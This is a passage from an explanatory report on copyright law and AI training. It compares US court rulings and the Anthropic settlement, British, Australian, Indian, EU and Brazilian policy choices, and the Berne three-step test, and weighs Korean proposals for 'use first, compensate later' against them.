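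In *Kadrey v. Meta*, the judge took that complaint much more seriously. Jensen quotes the court's finding that no earlier case had involved a use both so transformative and so capable of diluting the market for the originals. Meta won because the authors presented no meaningful evidence of dilution. Another group of authors could win with better evidence, so *Kadrey* is a weak precedent for developers.

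*Bartz* may explain part of the foreign demand for Korean books. A company that buys one copy of each title and scans it in the United States can cite a ruling that this is lawful there. A single trial judge made the ruling and other courts need not follow it, but it lowers the legal risk of scanning.

The developer lost the first case to reach an appeals court. Ross Intelligence, a start-up, had trained a legal search tool on material derived from Westlaw's headnotes, the short summaries of legal points that Thomson Reuters' editors write. On 29 September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the ruling that Ross had infringed copyright, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*. ZDNet Korea reported in December that a company's request for a rehearing had failed, and that company is very probably Ross.

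Ross built a competitor to the product it copied, so the case closely resembles the Culture Ministry's example of the textbook company. The judges stressed that it was not a generative AI case, but lawyers expect to test its reasoning in such cases soon, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. Madigan (2026) presents the rights holders' reading in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) objects that the court should not have protected the headnotes, since there are few ways to state a legal point briefly. Naver could make a similar argument about very short news reports.

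The case also supports the Korean start-ups' complaint about uncertainty, because a fair use defence that takes six years to test is of little use to a firm with a dozen staff, even if it would succeed. Thomson Reuters sued in 2020, and Ross closed in 2021, blaming the cost of the lawsuit. The appeal ruling came more than five years after Ross closed.

Large developers were buying licences, and The Asia Business Daily listed deals with News Corporation, Reddit and Time. It wrote in January that the argument that fair use makes payment unnecessary had effectively "lost its place in the market" in 2025, but two courts accepted that argument the same year. American developers seem to pay partly because they might lose in court, which fits the creators' view that uncertainty gives them bargaining power.

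### Piracy and the Anthropic settlement

An American judge ruled that Anthropic's training of AI models on books was fair use, but the company still agreed to pay US$1.5 billion because it had also downloaded millions of books from pirate sites. The judge held that later training models on some of those books did not by itself make the pirated library fair use. The settlement received final court approval in July 2026.

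The settlement covers about 480,000 works and pays roughly US$3,100 for each before legal costs. That is more than six times the price the Korean Publishers Association recommends for the book in Park's example. Anthropic was paying to avoid the large fixed sums that American courts can award for each work a company deliberately pirates, so the figure is not a market price for training data. The settlement also gave the company no licence to train on the books in future.

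The list has 21 titles by Korean authors, including Han Kang's *Human Acts*, Shin Kyung-sook's *Please Look After Mom*, Kim Young-ha's *Your Republic Is Calling You* and Hwang Sun-mi's *The Hen Who Dreamed She Could Fly*. 천 reports that the Literature Translation Institute of Korea has promised to help the authors get their compensation. At the average rate, the 21 titles would bring in about US$66,000 in total, which the authors may have to share with their publishers.

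The list proves that Anthropic obtained pirated copies of the books, but not that the company trained a model on each one. It is also not a full count of the Korean books Anthropic copied. Anthropic allegedly downloaded more than seven million files, but the settlement covers only books with a timely American copyright registration, which favours English translations. A novel published only in Korean would probably be missing from the list even if Anthropic had copied it.

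Korean creators can cite the settlement as proof that AI companies have taken books illegally and that lawsuits can make them pay, but not as a ruling that training requires permission, because the same judge had held that it did not. The distinction between obtaining books illegally and training on them also matters for Korean legislation. The Council's proposed exception is limited to works that a developer can lawfully access, so it would not excuse downloads from a pirate site.

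### Why Britain and Australia decided against an exception

In December 2024 the British government proposed a copyright exception for AI training with an opt-out for rights holders, much like the EU's. Its reasons were similar to those given in Korea. It argued that unclear law was driving developers to train abroad, which put small British firms at a disadvantage because they could not do the same.

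In March 2026 ministers announced that this was no longer their preferred option. In their May letter, IMPF and the other signatories quoted the ministers' explanation that most of the creative industries had "overwhelmingly rejected" it. The ministers also cited doubts about whether opt-outs work, gaps in the evidence, the growth of voluntary licensing and the fact that other countries were still developing their approaches.

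According to the letter, 3% of the consultation's 11,500 respondents supported an exception. Anyone could respond and creators' groups campaigned hard, so the figure reflects how strongly creators felt rather than public opinion. The doubts about opt-outs and evidence are better reasons for Korea to hesitate, because they do not depend on who replied.

Britain kept its existing rule, which requires permission for commercial training done in Britain. In *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, the High Court held that an image model trained elsewhere was not an "infringing copy", because it did not store the pictures. Unless a higher court disagrees, a developer can train such a model abroad and sell it in Britain without that permission. A strict rule in Korea could have the same gap, depending on how the court decides the broadcasters' suit against OpenAI.

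Australia ruled out a TDM exception in October 2025, after its Productivity Commission, a government advisory body, had raised the possibility. The government said it wanted to give certainty to Australian creators. It also asked an expert group to consider whether the country needed a new system of paid collective licences for AI.

The letter's signatories also wrote that "many countries" had considered TDM exceptions and rejected them. They named only these two.

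### Proposals for compulsory payment

India has proposed the closest parallel to "use first, compensate later". In December 2025, a week before the Council published its draft, a working paper from India's industry ministry recommended a compulsory licence for AI training. The licence would let developers train on any work they could lawfully access, and owners could not refuse. Once a developer earned money from its model, it would pay a share of the revenue to a central body, which would pass it on to owners. A government-appointed committee would set the rate.

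India's plan specifies who pays, who collects and who sets the price, all of which the Council left open. Its charge on revenue, like 염's levy, would avoid the problem of proof. But songwriters would lose the right to refuse, and the central body would still have to decide how much each song deserved. India's technology industry association also objected, because it wanted a TDM exception without payment. Its objection partly supports Cho Younggi's prediction that nobody would agree to an official compensation scheme.

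European politicians have also considered compulsory payment. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, proposed making developers pay immediately while the EU reformed its law. In January 2026 the Parliament's legal affairs committee adopted an amended version of Voss's report. According to Jensen, the committee demanded fair payment but rejected a general licence that would let developers train on everything for a flat fee. It also wanted news publishers to be able to refuse the use of their work for training.

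Szpunar's opinion in a different case suggests that EU law may require this combination for the press. Belgium had created a supervised procedure for publishers to negotiate payment from online services. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Press release No 168/26* (2026), Szpunar accepts such schemes in principle, provided publishers can still refuse the use and both sides remain free not to sign a contract. The case is not about AI training, but if the judges agree with him, a European government would find it hard to impose India's model on newspapers.

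Brazil's Senate chose a similar combination in December 2024, when it passed an AI bill that would require payment for commercial training and also let copyright owners prohibit it. No country discussed here has a law in force that allows AI training first and compels payment afterwards, as the Council proposed. If Korea adopted the proposal for a wide range of works, it could not learn from another country's experience.

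### The three-step test

The copyright treaties that Korea has joined limit what it can allow. The limit first appeared in the Berne Convention, the oldest of the main treaties, and the World Trade Organization (WTO) later adopted it in its agreement on intellectual property. An exception has to pass three steps:

1. It applies only in certain special cases.
2. It does not conflict with a normal exploitation of the work.
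3. It does not unreasonably prejudice the owner's legitimate interests.

Failing any one step breaks the treaty. A WTO panel explained the steps in 2000, when the European Union challenged an American law that let many bars and shops play broadcast music without paying. The panel held that a special case must be clearly defined and narrow. The American exemption failed partly because it covered about 70% of bars and restaurants. On the second step, the panel asked whether the free use competes with the ways owners normally earn money from a work, including ways likely to become important.

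Payment matters mainly at the third step. The diplomats who wrote the test into the Berne Convention in 1967 recorded that fair payment could make an otherwise unreasonable harm acceptable, but they did not think it could justify a use that conflicted with normal exploitation of the work. A government therefore cannot satisfy the test just by promising to pay creators.

Lawyers disagree about whether Europe's exception passes the three-step test. In a French government report that Maurel quotes, the law professor Alexandra Bensamoun doubted that such massive copying could be a "special case". Bensamoun also suggested that the exception competes with a potential market for licences. *Generative AI and the scope of EU copyright law* says that AI output which substitutes for the original works can affect their normal exploitation. Szpunar considered all three steps and concluded that they did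 not require a narrower reading of the exception. This conclusion helps the Council, but the exception Szpunar judged includes an opt-out, and one without an opt-out would be harder to defend.

#### The December draft

The December draft, as the press reported it, would probably have had trouble meeting the second step. It covered songs, scripts and articles whose owners were known and had not opted out, and some of those owners were already selling licences. A free exception would have competed with those sales unless owners could opt out easily enough to protect them.

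It was also doubtful that the draft met the first step. "AI training" is a specific purpose, but the draft covered every kind of work on the web and every developer. At the third step, the Council could cite its promise of fair compensation, but that would have been a weak argument because the promise set no rate and gave no one a duty to pay.

The opt-out might have raised a separate treaty problem. The Berne Convention bars countries from making foreign authors complete formalities to enjoy their rights, and rights holders can argue that a compulsory machine-readable notice is a formality. The EU's opt-out has been open to the same argument since 2019, and the WTO has not ruled against it.

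#### The final plan

The final plan is much safer because developers would have to negotiate for works that have a market, so the exception would not interfere with most normal exploitation. Using an anonymous forum post easily passes the second step because its author was not selling it, and the harm at the third step is small for the same reason.

The weak point is that "market" is undefined. A definition that left out independent web novels would conflict with their normal exploitation, and leaving it undefined could fail the panel's requirement that a special case be clearly defined. A test of ordinary sale would mostly solve both problems. The Council's rule for public-interest AI projects carries more risk because it does not exclude works with a market. The general exception that the Council still called "ultimately" desirable also carries more risk.

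The treaty argument in the May letter is therefore a fair objection to the December draft and to any general exception that might follow, but a weak one to a law limited to works that nobody sells, with an opt-out that ordinary people can use.

Even a clear breach might not help creators quickly. Only governments can bring a WTO complaint, so a Korean songwriter would have to persuade another country to bring one on behalf of that country's own authors. After the United States lost the case about bars and shops, it paid Europe compensation and left its law unchanged.

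### Which claims about the trend hold

The groups were right that governments were becoming more cautious. Britain and Australia rejected copyright exceptions for AI training, the EU added a disclosure duty, and EU and French lawmakers were looking for ways to make developers pay for the work they used or prove what they had used. The Council could not truthfully have told creators that all advanced countries were moving towards letting developers train on copyrighted work without paying.

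The groups were wrong to describe prior permission as the emerging world rule, at least in law. The EU, Japan and Singapore have kept their exceptions, and Szpunar's opinion has made the EU's exception look more secure than it did when the groups issued their statement. Much of the change they cited consists of proposals, guidance and private contracts. These can be early signs of new law, but proposals don't always become law, as the British government's proposed opt-out shows.

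The Council described the law in force more accurately than the creator groups did. Major economies have exceptions for commercial training, and the Council's final plan correctly said that these usually come with safeguards. The exceptions are weaker support for "use first, compensate later", because Europe, Japan and Singapore do not make developers pay for the training they permit. The Council also did not need foreign precedent for its final rule on songs and news, which is stricter than the law in all three places. A European developer may train on a song it can lawfully access if the owner has not opted out, whereas the Council wants a Korean developer to negotiate with KOMCA first.
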